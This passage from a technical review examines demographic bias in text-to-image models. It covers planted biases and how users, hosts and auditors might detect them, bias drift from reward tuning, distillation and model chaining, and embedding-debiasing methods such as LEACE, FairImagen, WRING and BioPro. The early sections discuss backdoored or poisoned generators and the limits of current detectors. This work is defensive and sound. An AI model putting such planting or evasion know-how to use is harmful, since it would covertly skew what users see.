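| Cowboy hat | 85–89% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 86–90% | 11.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |

The remaining rates average 12 to 20%, which is too high to call negligible, as the paper's summary does. The judges also disagree widely on some results. For an older editing method that Cai and colleagues used for comparison, two judges found the planted race in at least 95% of images, while Gemini found it in 1.7%. If all three judged the same images, at least one was badly wrong.

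A low rate after correction means the method worked for a planted cowboy hat, but not necessarily for a planted gender. If the planted gender appears in only 8% of images, about 92% presumably show the other one. The fairness discrepancy for that split is 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.564 that Shi and colleagues measured for uncorrected Stable Diffusion. AutoDebias may therefore have replaced the planted bias with a bias toward the other gender. Reporting the shares of both genders would show whether it did.

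### What users, hosts and auditors could detect

A user normally sees a few images and has no unmodified model for comparison. Ten images would be enough to notice a rise from 18% to 81% if the user knew which trait to count and how common it should be. A change of mood is harder to count, and participants in the study by Huang and colleagues could not tell that images had been tampered with even when the originals were beside them. A service could also shift the embedding for only some of its customers, and a customer could then learn little from their own images without comparing them with other people's.

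A company that hosts other people's models can generate images on a much larger scale. Vice and colleagues audited 103 models, showing that a single set of prompts can cover a large catalogue. But the earlier calibration suggests that such an audit could easily miss a bias that affects only a few prompts. If the uploader names the original model, the host can do better by running both versions with the same prompts and random noise and looking for consistent differences.

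Detectors that need only prompts and images could also help a host. *BlackMirror* (2026) points out that many older detectors look for images that resemble one another, whereas newer backdoors change one part of the image and let the rest vary. Its method checks each image for elements the prompt didn't request, then tests whether the same element persists across varied prompts. An ordinary stereotype can also persist this way, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone planted the bias.

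An auditor with the model's weights and an unmodified copy could detect an embedding shift fairly directly, by giving both versions the same prompt and comparing what reaches the image generator. Altered training data is harder to trace, because any further training changes many weights. Naseh and colleagues tried grouping the model's compressed images into two clusters. In the skin-tone test, 70% of the prompts with the affected wording fell into one cluster in the altered model, compared with 59% in the unmodified one. Finding this modest difference required knowing the wording beforehand.

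The prompt search by Plitsis and colleagues could narrow down where to look, since it uses internal activations to find wording that skews a model. The auditor must still choose the trait in advance, and Plitsis and colleagues did not test it on planted biases.

None of these studies documents a planted demographic bias in an image generator outside the laboratory; the researchers created every altered model themselves. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because the available detectors work best when someone already suspects particular prompts or traits. Similarly, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors for text models score well on standard benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether they would reliably find backdoors in practice.

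## Experiments on how later training and reuse shift bias

Developers can unintentionally shift bias when they tune image generators to match human preferences, distil them into faster versions, connect them to other models or train new models on their images. Experiments on each of these practices have found shifts, but not all in the same direction.

### Maximising a reward model's score

A reward model takes an image I and a prompt p and computes a score, R(I, p), meant to measure the image's quality. The reward model PickScore learned from the choices of web users who entered a prompt and picked the better of two images. ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) learned from people's rankings of several images for the same prompt. Developers use the scores to filter training data, choose the best of several generated images and tune generators.

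Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how the people in an image change when a program maximises its score. Their method, ReNO, leaves the generator G unchanged and searches for the starting noise ε that gives the highest score:

ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p).

The program starts from some noise and improves it over 100 rounds:

ε ← ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)].

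Here η is the step size, K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and λ sets the weight of the reward. The three generators, including SDXL-Turbo, were fast versions that can generate an image in a single denoising step.

To test for changes in race, the researchers needed images of different groups from prompts that named no group. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt for a doctor, then maximised the reward starting from that noise. They labelled each result by comparing its CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of photographs of people with self-reported race and gender.

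After optimization with ImageReward and HPS, over 80% of the images of Black people were classified as White. Across all non-White groups, this share was 76% for ImageReward, 89% for HPS and 36% when CLIP provided the score. The great majority of images initially classified as White kept that label. Optimizing with ImageReward also changed the label from female to male in more than 39% of the images of women.

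The unusual starting noise might have been so fragile that any further change would return the image to the generator's default. To check whether direction mattered, Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the sign of λ and minimised the score. Black, Latino and Asian people then kept their labels much more often, which suggests that the reward was responsible. The labels are less certain because HPS is a modified version of CLIP and the classifier also used CLIP, so the program may partly have exploited quirks that the two share. Human labels would show how much of the change people can see.

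In a separate test, the prompts named a gender and often a race and an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza. Maximising PickScore raised the share of images that a filter flagged for sexual content by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The filter has four levels, and the researchers counted everything above "neutral", so the flagged images were not all explicit. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

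### Scores for matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing images, which removes the generator from the test. They used sets of images that show people of different races and genders but are otherwise as similar as possible. One collection contains artificial faces, and two others show people in various jobs and surroundings. For each prompt, they fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error.

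If race and gender had no effect on the scores, β₁, β₂ and β₃ would all be about zero. For prompts that named an occupation, the gender difference followed US employment figures, with women's faces tending to score higher for jobs that women usually do. However, men's faces scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while women's faces did not score higher for majority-male ones.

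HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". A general link between White people and praise therefore can't explain the ranking. However, some of the matched images also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

These experiments used ReNO, which optimises each image separately without retraining the generator. Reward-based training instead adjusts one set of weights for all prompts. Training on a biased score could plausibly shift a generator's outputs, but the 80% figure does not measure how large that shift would be.

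### Training a generator on the scores

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned the weights of the same base video-generation model with different reward models. They then generated videos of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, using prompts that did not specify gender. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos.

The researchers also trained two reward models of their own, one to score men higher and one to score women higher. In the table, the score gap is the average score for images of men minus the average for images of women, in standard deviations. The last column converts the paper's gender score into a share of men.

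| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The direction of the shift matched the sign of the score gap every time. The researchers chose the gender preference of the last two reward models, so this is good evidence that a reward model's gender preference can carry over into a generator.

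The size of the gender gap was a poor predictor of the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 had a gap of only −0.10 but moved the outputs further toward women than the reward model built to do so. Something else in the scores or the tuning must also affect the shift. A reward model with no gender gap would have been a useful control, but Cai and colleagues chose not to train one. They argue that it would only reinforce the base model's male skew, but they did not test this.

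Their results for ethnicity are harder to use. Each group's score is its share of the videos minus one seventh, so it can't be lower than about −0.14, yet some reported values are below −0.4. Their test of the reward models also conflicts with Abdel Magid and colleagues' ranking. On images of whole scenes, HPSv2.0 scored White people lowest of the seven groups. A reward model's apparent racial preference may therefore depend on its version and the test images.

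### Attractive faces

A preference for attractive faces may help explain why some reward models favour women. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the real face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality.

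Reward models showed a similar pattern. The researchers edited 40 facial traits one at a time, and attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of five reward models trained on human preferences. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.68.

They then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. In both cases, the faces became younger, more often female, and more attractive according to an automatic rating. This matches the direction Cai and colleagues found for the same two reward models. The tuning results do not show that attractiveness caused the shift in gender, because PickScore also rose with youth and lipstick, which are hard to separate from attractiveness.

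The preference can override the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues used ReNO on "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator's average attractiveness rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also adjusted the scores to remove their link with attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. This result covers only the scores, so it is still unknown whether a generator tuned on the adjusted scores would drift less.

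### Faster versions of the same model

Distillation trains a model to reproduce the original's output in a few denoising steps instead of many. *BiasIG* compared SDXL with three distilled versions, using prompts that did not specify sex, race or age. Its score is (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle between the vector of group shares in the generated images and the vector of reference shares. Higher scores mean less bias. SDXL scored 89.3, SDXL-Turbo 87.8, LCM-SDXL 86.9 and SDXL-Lightning 85.8.

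These differences look small partly because the scale is compressed. With two groups and an even reference, a model that draws only men still scores 85.4. In that simplified case, a fall from 89.3 to 85.8 would mean a change from an 89/11 split to about 99/1. The real scores average over several attributes and references, so they can't be converted into splits this way.

All three distilled versions scored lower than the original, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they also use fewer steps, and the number of steps can affect the gender split even when the weights stay the same. *BiasIG* attributes the loss to distillation sacrificing demographic balance for speed, but does not separate the effect of distillation from that of using fewer steps. Among the video models, men made up about 88% of the people in videos from VideoCrafter-2 and 90% in those from its distilled version, which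 Cai and colleagues used as their base model. That is a much smaller change than most of the reward models caused.

*BiasIG* also found that specifying one attribute can skew another. For the prompt "tennis player", SDXL-Turbo drew women 51% of the time. Adding a race to the prompt changed that share to 56% for White players, 40% for Black players, 35% for East Asian players and 22% for South Asian players. The weights did not change, so this is an effect of prompting, but it matters for correction because a developer who balanced race by using the four prompts equally often would lower the overall share of women from 51% to 38%. *BiasIG* suggests that the training data contained few South Asian women athletes, but did not check the data.

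### Passing images through descriptions

Some systems pass one model's output to another. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started with photographs of people doing various activities or showing various emotions. A vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, described the activity or emotion in each photograph in up to 60 words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new image from the description. The researchers then compared the people in the new images with those in the originals.

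For dance and music, the share of women rose from 23% to 66%, and the share of younger people from 33% to 86%. In a collection of close-up faces, the share of women among happy people rose from 59% to 92%. The share of women in sports images also rose, from about 9% to 20%, contrary to the usual stereotype.

Shifts in skin tone and ethnicity were less consistent. Images of work showed more light-skinned people after the exchange, while images of dance and music showed fewer. Among the happy close-up faces, the share of Asian people fell from 16% to 0.7%, but the share of Black people rose from 8% to 20%.

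The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so the generator usually had to fill in these traits itself. Its defaults probably account for much of the shift. In a smaller test that supports this explanation, Dogan and colleagues started from prompts such as "a person feeling happy" instead of photographs, and the generated people were also mostly young, female and light-skinned.

Dogan and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's reliance on irrelevant areas such as hair may contribute. In the full-scene photographs, however, its activation was spread almost evenly over hair, face, body and background, at 22% to 28% each, which is weak evidence that it relies on hair in particular.

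Labelling also differed between the two sets, since the original photographs came with labels and LLaVA labelled the generated images. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that a LLaVA model mostly guessed "male" when gender was unclear, so labelling errors probably don't explain the rise in women. They could still distort the results for age and ethnicity.

The large experiments used only one round of description and generation, because consecutive outputs in preliminary runs were already very similar. The study therefore does not show that bias grows with each exchange. Neither model was retrained, so the shift came entirely from how the two were connected.

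### Training new models on generated images

Generated images can also end up in the training data of later models. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects bias, using about 2.8 million captioned web images. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the images with ones Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions. They trained a CLIP-style model on each version three times and averaged the results.

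As the share of generated images grew, the gap between age groups in image search widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the bias measurements for the CLIP-style model had no clear trend.

Chen and colleagues also trained two captioning models on a smaller collection. In one model, a measure of how much the captions exaggerated associations with skin tone rose from 1.1 with only real images to 3.1 with only generated ones. In the other, it was 2.2 in both cases.

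They offer two possible reasons for the lack of a general increase. The original images were already skewed. In the validation set, 3,166 were labelled as showing lighter-skinned people and 318 as showing darker-skinned people. Replacing the originals with similarly skewed images might therefore change little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also often blurred faces, which could have made it harder for the new models to learn associations with gender or age. Newer generators draw clearer faces, so the reassuring results may not carry over to them.

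The experiment covered only one generation of training. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) repeatedly added generated images to the training data of classifiers for coloured digits and everyday images. Bias again changed in different ways depending on the dataset, the type of classifier and the quality of the generator. This supports the earlier finding that amplification isn't inevitable, but coloured digits are a poor substitute for images of people, and whether repeated training amplifies bias in large image generators remains an open question.

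### Whether the shifts have a common cause

The demographic direction in which tuning on human preferences shifts a model's outputs depends on the reward model. Cai and colleagues tuned the same base model with the same procedure each time, but HPSv2.0 moved the outputs toward men, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore moved them toward women. Drift can also reduce a skew, as in the fall from 90% to 61% men.

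A return to common defaults could be a shared explanation for some of the other results. A short description discards details about a person, and distillation might discard a model's rarer outputs. In both cases, the images would become more like those the generator produces most readily. This explanation fits the exchange between models fairly well, but nobody has tested it for distillation. It also doesn't explain why training on generated images sometimes narrowed the gap between groups.

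Human preferences could influence those defaults. If developers had tuned a generator on scores that favour attractive faces, its default person might be younger and more often female, and any system that used the generator would inherit this. Testing this hypothesis would require running the same exchange with a generator before and after preference tuning.

### Monitoring a model for drift

A developer can detect drift by running the old and new versions with the same prompts and random seeds. A host could look for a planted bias in a similar way. Cai and colleagues used fixed prompts with ten seeds each. The guidance scale, number of steps and labelling model should also stay the same, because the effect of changing them could be mistaken for a change in the model. If the new version needs different settings, as a distilled one usually does, the developer can also run the old version with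 settings as close as possible to the new ones.

Using the same seeds can make the comparison more precise. Suppose a model generates 1,000 images, and after tuning, 60 people change from male to female and 30 from female to male. The share of women has risen by 3 percentage points. Because the images are paired, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(60 + 30) / 1,000 ≈ 1.9 points,

so the rise is unlikely to be chance. With separate random seeds and a roughly even split, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the same rise would be inconclusive. The advantage shrinks if the update changes the images so much that a seed no longer produces a similar picture.

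As in other audits, the developer should check the results for each prompt as well as the average. Dogan and colleagues suggest monitoring continuously and intervening when a group's share moves past a set threshold. The monitoring records would also show whether further tuning had weakened an earlier correction.

Internal measurements could help locate a change. If tuning leaves the text encoder untouched, the embedding of "doctor" will be identical before and after, even if the images change, so the developer would need to save activations from the denoising network for the same prompts, seeds and steps. An old gender probe may also fail on the new activations only because their coordinates have shifted, which could look like a loss of gender information. Training a new probe on the tuned version would show whether that information is still there. Moving each version's activations a comparable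 amount along its own gender direction would then show whether this affects the images more after tuning than before.

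## Removing gender and race from embeddings: theory and tests

A developer who has found a gender direction in a model's embeddings can try to correct the bias by deleting that direction. A program measures how far the embedding of "doctor" points along it, subtracts that part and passes the rest to the image network. This takes almost no computing time and doesn't change the model's weights. But other parts of the embedding can still encode gender, and even when the prompt carries no information about gender, the image network still determines the gender of the person in the image.

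### Orthogonal projection

Let v be an embedding and u an attribute direction of length 1. The corrected vector v′ should have no component along u and otherwise stay as close to v as possible. The smallest such change moves v only along u, so v′ = v − c·u for some number c. Since u · u = 1, setting u · v′ to zero gives c = u · v, and therefore

v′ = v − (u · v) u.

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0), the component along u is 0.6, and the corrected vector is (0, 0.8). To remove several directions at once, for instance one for each racial group, a program puts them in the columns of a matrix A and multiplies v by

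P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

Projection fails to remove gender information when a second axis is correlated with the gender axis. Let the horizontal axis stand for gender, with female positive, and the vertical axis for care work. Suppose "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), "nanny" at (0.5, 0.7), "mechanic" at (−0.6, −0.8) and "plumber" at (−0.5, −0.7). Projection sets every first coordinate to zero, but the second coordinates are still 0.8, 0.7, −0.8 and −0.7, so one can still identify the words that leaned female by their positive sign.

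Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that gender information remained in word embeddings that Bolukbasi and others had corrected by projection. They took the 500 words that had leaned most male before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most female, and sorted them into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to explicitly masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

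Some of that clustering reflects ordinary meaning. "Nurse" and "caregiver" belong together whatever their gender associations, and a correction that separated them would damage the embedding. The experiment also used only the most strongly gendered words. Even so, it is good evidence that removing an embedding's component along one direction does not make the embedding neutral.

### What equal averages guarantee

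In the invented example, projection left the two groups of words with different averages on the second axis, 0.75 and −0.75. *LEACE* (2023) proves that such averages determine whether a linear predictor, which computes b + Wx from an embedding x, can work. For every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean embedding.

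The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction. That average prediction is b + Wμ, where μ is the group's mean embedding. If μ is the same for every group, so is the average prediction, and always outputting b + Wμ does at least as well as the original predictor.

The paper's method, LEAST-squares Concept Erasure, makes the groups' mean embeddings equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance, projects away the directions that correlate with the group, and reverses the rescaling. In a test on short biographies, a linear classifier could no longer tell men from women in the embeddings of the language model BERT, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men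 and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings.

A nonlinear predictor can still identify a group when the group means are equal. For example, if group A lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups have the mean (0, 0), so the theorem applies. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every member of A and −1 for every member of B. The theorem also requires a convex loss, and the number of errors is not a convex loss. A straight line can therefore classify three of the four points correctly by separating (1, 1) from the others.

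He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested how much information about a trait remains after erasure in practice. They used LEACE to remove one trait at a time from face embeddings produced by CLIP and three other image encoders, then trained classifiers to recover it. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random face with the trait above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used for the erasure, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored 0.538 to 0.554, because the two groups' means are only approximately equal there. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. A developer who checks an erased embedding only with a linear classifier could therefore conclude that a trait is gone when it is still easy to recover.

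They also proved that equalising the averages has a drawback when the trait is associated with something useful. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for doctors, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a collection are nurses, so the coordinate averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. An eraser could equalise these averages by lowering every woman's value by 0.6, but female nurses would then be at 0.4 and male nurses at 1, so the value would reveal a nurse's gender. As long as the embedding still separates the occupations linearly, no linear eraser can equalise the averages both overall and within each occupation.

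Erasing one feature from embeddings can make a correlated feature much harder to detect. In a hospital's collection of chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing information about the tube from the embeddings with LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. He et al. then erased the tube's average effect within each diagnosis instead, which kept the score at 0.865. Their strongest classifiers could still detect the tube about equally well after either method.

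### From a neutral prompt to a balanced image

An image generator is nonlinear, so it could use information that linear erasure leaves behind. Cross-attention performs the multiplication from the example with groups A and B, because it multiplies each word's value by a weight that depends on the word's key. If one coordinate affects the key and another affects the value, the result depends on both together.

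That shows only what a generator could do. Even complete erasure might not balance the images, because the network must still generate a person and may favor one group by default. Wu and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggest this, since the gap between the genders was tiny in the text embedding but not after denoising.

The trials of embedding corrections suggest that removing gender is not enough. The table gives the share of the more common gender in each occupation, averaged across occupations and converted from each study's own measure. An average of 50% would mean an even split in every occupation.

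| Generator | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Projection with calibration | 95% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fair Mapping | 95% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | SAL (linear erasure) | 92% | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | FairImagen | 92% | 72% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Projection alone | 93% | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | FairImagen | 93% | 73% |
| FLUX.1-dev | BioPro | 93% | 68% |

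The methods that mainly delete information hardly changed the images. This was true even of SAL, which *LEACE* proves equalises the group means when suitably configured. The methods that changed the images more also shift the embedding through training, added noise or a deliberate move toward the rarer gender. These results do not show whether the remaining skew came from leftover gender information or the generators' own defaults. Training a nonlinear probe on the erased embeddings would help. If the probe could not predict gender and the images were still skewed, the skew would have to come from the image network.

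### Directions from biased prompts

The first row of the table is a method from Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. They find the directions to remove by embedding prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". A few prompts describe gender imprecisely, so they calibrate the projection with pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which should become similar once gender is gone. If P₀ is the plain projection and zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of a pair, they minimise

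‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) · Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

over all pairs in a set S. The solution is a formula, so the method needs no training:

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) · Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse shrinks the directions in which the two members of a pair differ most. They shrink more as λ grows, and a large λ nearly removes them.

Calibration helped in a test where CLIP had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs. A large CLIP model's accuracy on its worst combination of gender and hair colour was 72.8% without correction, 71.1% with plain projection and 76.1% with calibration.

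Chuang and colleagues report that their method also made generated images more diverse, but later comparisons found no benefit for occupations. The method slightly increased gender skew in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and left it at 92% in FLUX.1-dev. Racial skew also rose in the Stable Diffusion test, by as much as if the largest of four groups had grown from 70% to 77% and the other three were equally common. Researchers promoting rival methods ran these comparisons, and they may not have tuned an older method as carefully as their own. Still, two separate teams using different generators both found no benefit.

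### Equal distance from each group

Two other methods train a small network to move a neutral prompt until it is equally far from the versions that name a group. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) places a linear network after the text encoder. Training penalises changes to the embeddings and unequal distances between "an image of a doctor" and its "male doctor" and "female doctor" versions. During image generation, a detector lets prompts that already name a gender or race skip the network.

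Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved modestly for 150 occupations, from 95% to 86%, and more for 20 emotions such as "confident", from 97% to 71%. The images also matched their prompts less well. The CLIP score for occupations fell from 0.232 to 0.202, and human ratings of the match fell from 3.7 to 3.1 points.

One of the paper's control experiments makes the result for occupations harder to interpret. Li and colleagues removed the fairness penalty and trained the model only on reproducing the original embeddings. This version still reduced the average skew from 95% to 90%, about half the full method's improvement. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing the embedding with an imperfect copy, which may lose information about the occupation as well as the gender.

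SANER, by Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, applies the same idea to ordinary captions. A program turns "A woman is eating salad" into "A person is eating salad", and also writes versions with "woman" and "man". A small network r then corrects the neutral embedding z,

h = z + r(z),

and training makes h equally similar to the two gendered versions. Other parts of the training keep captions that do name a gender close to their original embeddings. Because the program can write the gendered versions itself, nobody has to label the people in the images.

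Hirota and colleagues tested SANER on image search. They used CLIP to retrieve images matching neutral descriptions of people in various occupations, and measured how far the top 1,000 results were from equal shares. CLIP originally scored 33.7, equivalent to a split of about 70/30. SANER reduced the score to 14.5, or about 58/42, while projection raised it to 37.4. For descriptions using adjectives or activities instead of occupations, projection reduced the skew, but by less than SANER.

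Equal similarity is a weaker condition than it sounds. If the embeddings of "male doctor" and "female doctor" have the same length, the neutral prompt is equally similar to both exactly when its embedding has no component along the difference between them. For a single prompt, projection has the same target. SANER and Fair Mapping have the advantage that they can learn a suitable correction for each prompt and leave explicit prompts unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg's objection also applies to these methods, since the words in that study were equally close to both members of every gendered pair and still clustered by gender.

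### Adding noise after erasure

FairImagen, from Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, first uses Fair PCA, which compresses embeddings to the directions that preserve the most variation while penalising those that separate the groups. Fully neutral embeddings sometimes produced odd results, such as men with feminine features, so the program then adds a random amount of a group's direction back in:

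v″ = v′ + ε · δ · ν.

Here ν points from the overall average toward one group's average, δ is a random value drawn from that group's prompts, and ε sets the strength. Raising ε made the images more balanced, but they were lower in quality and matched the prompt less well.

In Stable Diffusion 3, FairImagen reduced the average share of the more common gender from 92% to 72%. The study used only 12 images per prompt, so even a balanced generator would have averaged about 61%. The prompt-match score fell from 0.785 to 0.771 and the image-quality score from 0.574 to 0.541. For race, the result was equivalent to reducing the largest of five groups from 85% to 69%, assuming that only one group was over-represented. When FairImagen corrected gender and race together, the equivalent share for the largest racial group was about 74%.

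Adding "man" or "woman" to equal numbers of prompts did better than any of the embedding methods, at 63%. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because someone had to write suitable prompts for each image. But if a service's operators know that users will ask for one doctor at a time, choosing "man" or "woman" at random is not much harder than adding random noise, and anyone can see what the program changed.

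*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) presents another training-free method, which splits the embedding into perpendicular parts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, it reports balanced gender for gender-neutral prompts and fewer images of the wrong gender for prompts that specify one. All of these methods edit the prompt once, before generation, whereas some later methods keep updating it during denoising.

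### WRING and other biases

Removing one bias can increase another. In the first example, projection turned (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which shortened the vector from 1 to 0.8. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vector's similarity to the second axis rose from 0.8 to 1. If that axis stands for race, correcting gender has strengthened the association with race by 25%. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, show that projection multiplies biases along unrelated directions by

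‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖,

where P here projects onto the part to be removed. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever the projection removes anything. For concepts related to the removed one, a further term can raise or lower the bias.

Their alternative, WRING, rotates the embedding instead of shortening it:

v′ = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖ · w.

The vector w has length 1, lies in the space spanned by the group directions and is equally similar to each of them. Suppose "woman" points along the first of three axes, "man" points along the second, and the third stands for something unrelated to gender. An embedding at (0.6, 0, 0.8) is closer to "woman" than to "man". WRING moves it to about (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which is equally similar to "woman" and "man" and keeps its similarity of 0.8 to the third axis. Projection would move it to (0, 0, 0.8) and raise that similarity to 1.

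In image-search tests on people and dogs, WRING generally changed other biases less than projection did. The results for classifying hair colour are more mixed. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, for four traits after correcting CLIP for gender only.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
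| WRING | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |

WRING did best on gender and did less harm than projection for age and nose shape. But for skin tone, it widened the gap by 3.6 points, more than three times as much as projection did. The guarantee covers similarities, not classification accuracy, and only for concepts whose directions are perpendicular to gender in the embedding.

Gerych and colleagues did not test image generation, and their argument may not carry over to it. Search ranks images by cosine similarity, which divides by vector length, so shortening a vector matters. An image-generation network receives the embedding itself, in which projection has left the third coordinate at 0.8. Other biases could still change, but not necessarily through the effect described by the formula.

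### BioPro and difference-aware fairness

Projection treats "a doctor" and "a female doctor" alike, so it can remove a gender that the user asked for. In an example from Hirota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion generated images of men for "a female doctor" when it used CLIP embeddings corrected by projection.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, argue that a correction should apply only where gender is unspecified. They draw on work on language models by Wang and others, who use the term "difference-aware fairness" for the idea that treating groups identically can be unfair when a difference is real and relevant, as in some legal exemptions or medical descriptions. A caption should say "person" when the person's gender isn't visible and "woman" when the picture clearly shows a woman. In image generation, the prompt "a doctor" should produce men and women about equally often, while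 "a female doctor" should always produce a woman.

For captions, BioPro compares the activations for 5,000 pairs of artificial images that differ mainly in the person's gender, and finds the main directions in which the paired activations differ. It then removes the component along those directions from a new image's activations, but only if that component is below a threshold. The threshold is based on the observation that images with visible gender tend to have a larger component than ambiguous ones.

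Lin and colleagues tested this on photographs that people had labelled as showing a man, a woman or someone of unclear gender. The table shows the percentage of captions with a gendered word. An ideal correction would lower the percentages in the first column of each pair and leave those in the second unchanged.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: unclear | LLaVA-1.5: visible | LLaVA-NeXT: unclear | LLaVA-NeXT: visible |
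|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 36.2% | 80.3% | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| Projection on every image | 20.3% | 61.9% | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% | 12.3% | 64.1% |

The threshold preserved some of the legitimate gender words, but far from all, and images with visible gender were about three times as common as images without it. In LLaVA-1.5, BioPro therefore removed gendered words from roughly 620 captions where they were justified and about 225 where they were not. By its own standard, the method is only partly selective. Removing a justified gender word is a less serious error than keeping an unjustified one, though, because "a person" is still a true description of a woman.

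Image generation needs a different approach, because a picture can't use a neutral word. BioPro adds a term that pulls the embeddings of one gender toward the other. For occupations whose images are mostly of women, it minimises

‖P − P⊥‖² + λ · ‖P Z_f − Z_m‖²,

where P⊥ is the ordinary projection and Z_f and Z_m hold the embeddings of female and male prompts. For occupations with mostly men, the two swap places. This term accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 93% to 68% in FLUX.1-dev, since projection alone reached only 92%. In the faster FLUX.1-schnell, the full method reduced the share from 98.5% to 60.4%.

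BioPro got the gender wrong for 0.2% of the explicit prompts, so Lin and colleagues left out the threshold for image generation. Plain projection made no such errors in this test, unlike in Hirota and colleagues' example, but it barely changed FLUX's images. The test covered only ten occupations, all chosen for their strong stereotypes. Before applying the method to an unfamiliar prompt, a developer would have to find out which gender its images show more often.

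### Deciding which contexts are neutral

A selective correction needs a rule for when to act. Word lists can catch "a female doctor", but some prompts imply a gender without naming one. Fu and colleagues tested "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", and count it as a success that FairImagen still drew mostly men. The Pope clearly implies a man, but the blacksmith is more debatable because the prompt gives only an occupation and a period, and images of only men may reflect either history or a stereotype about manual work. Commercial image generators have already drawn criticism for diversifying historical scenes.

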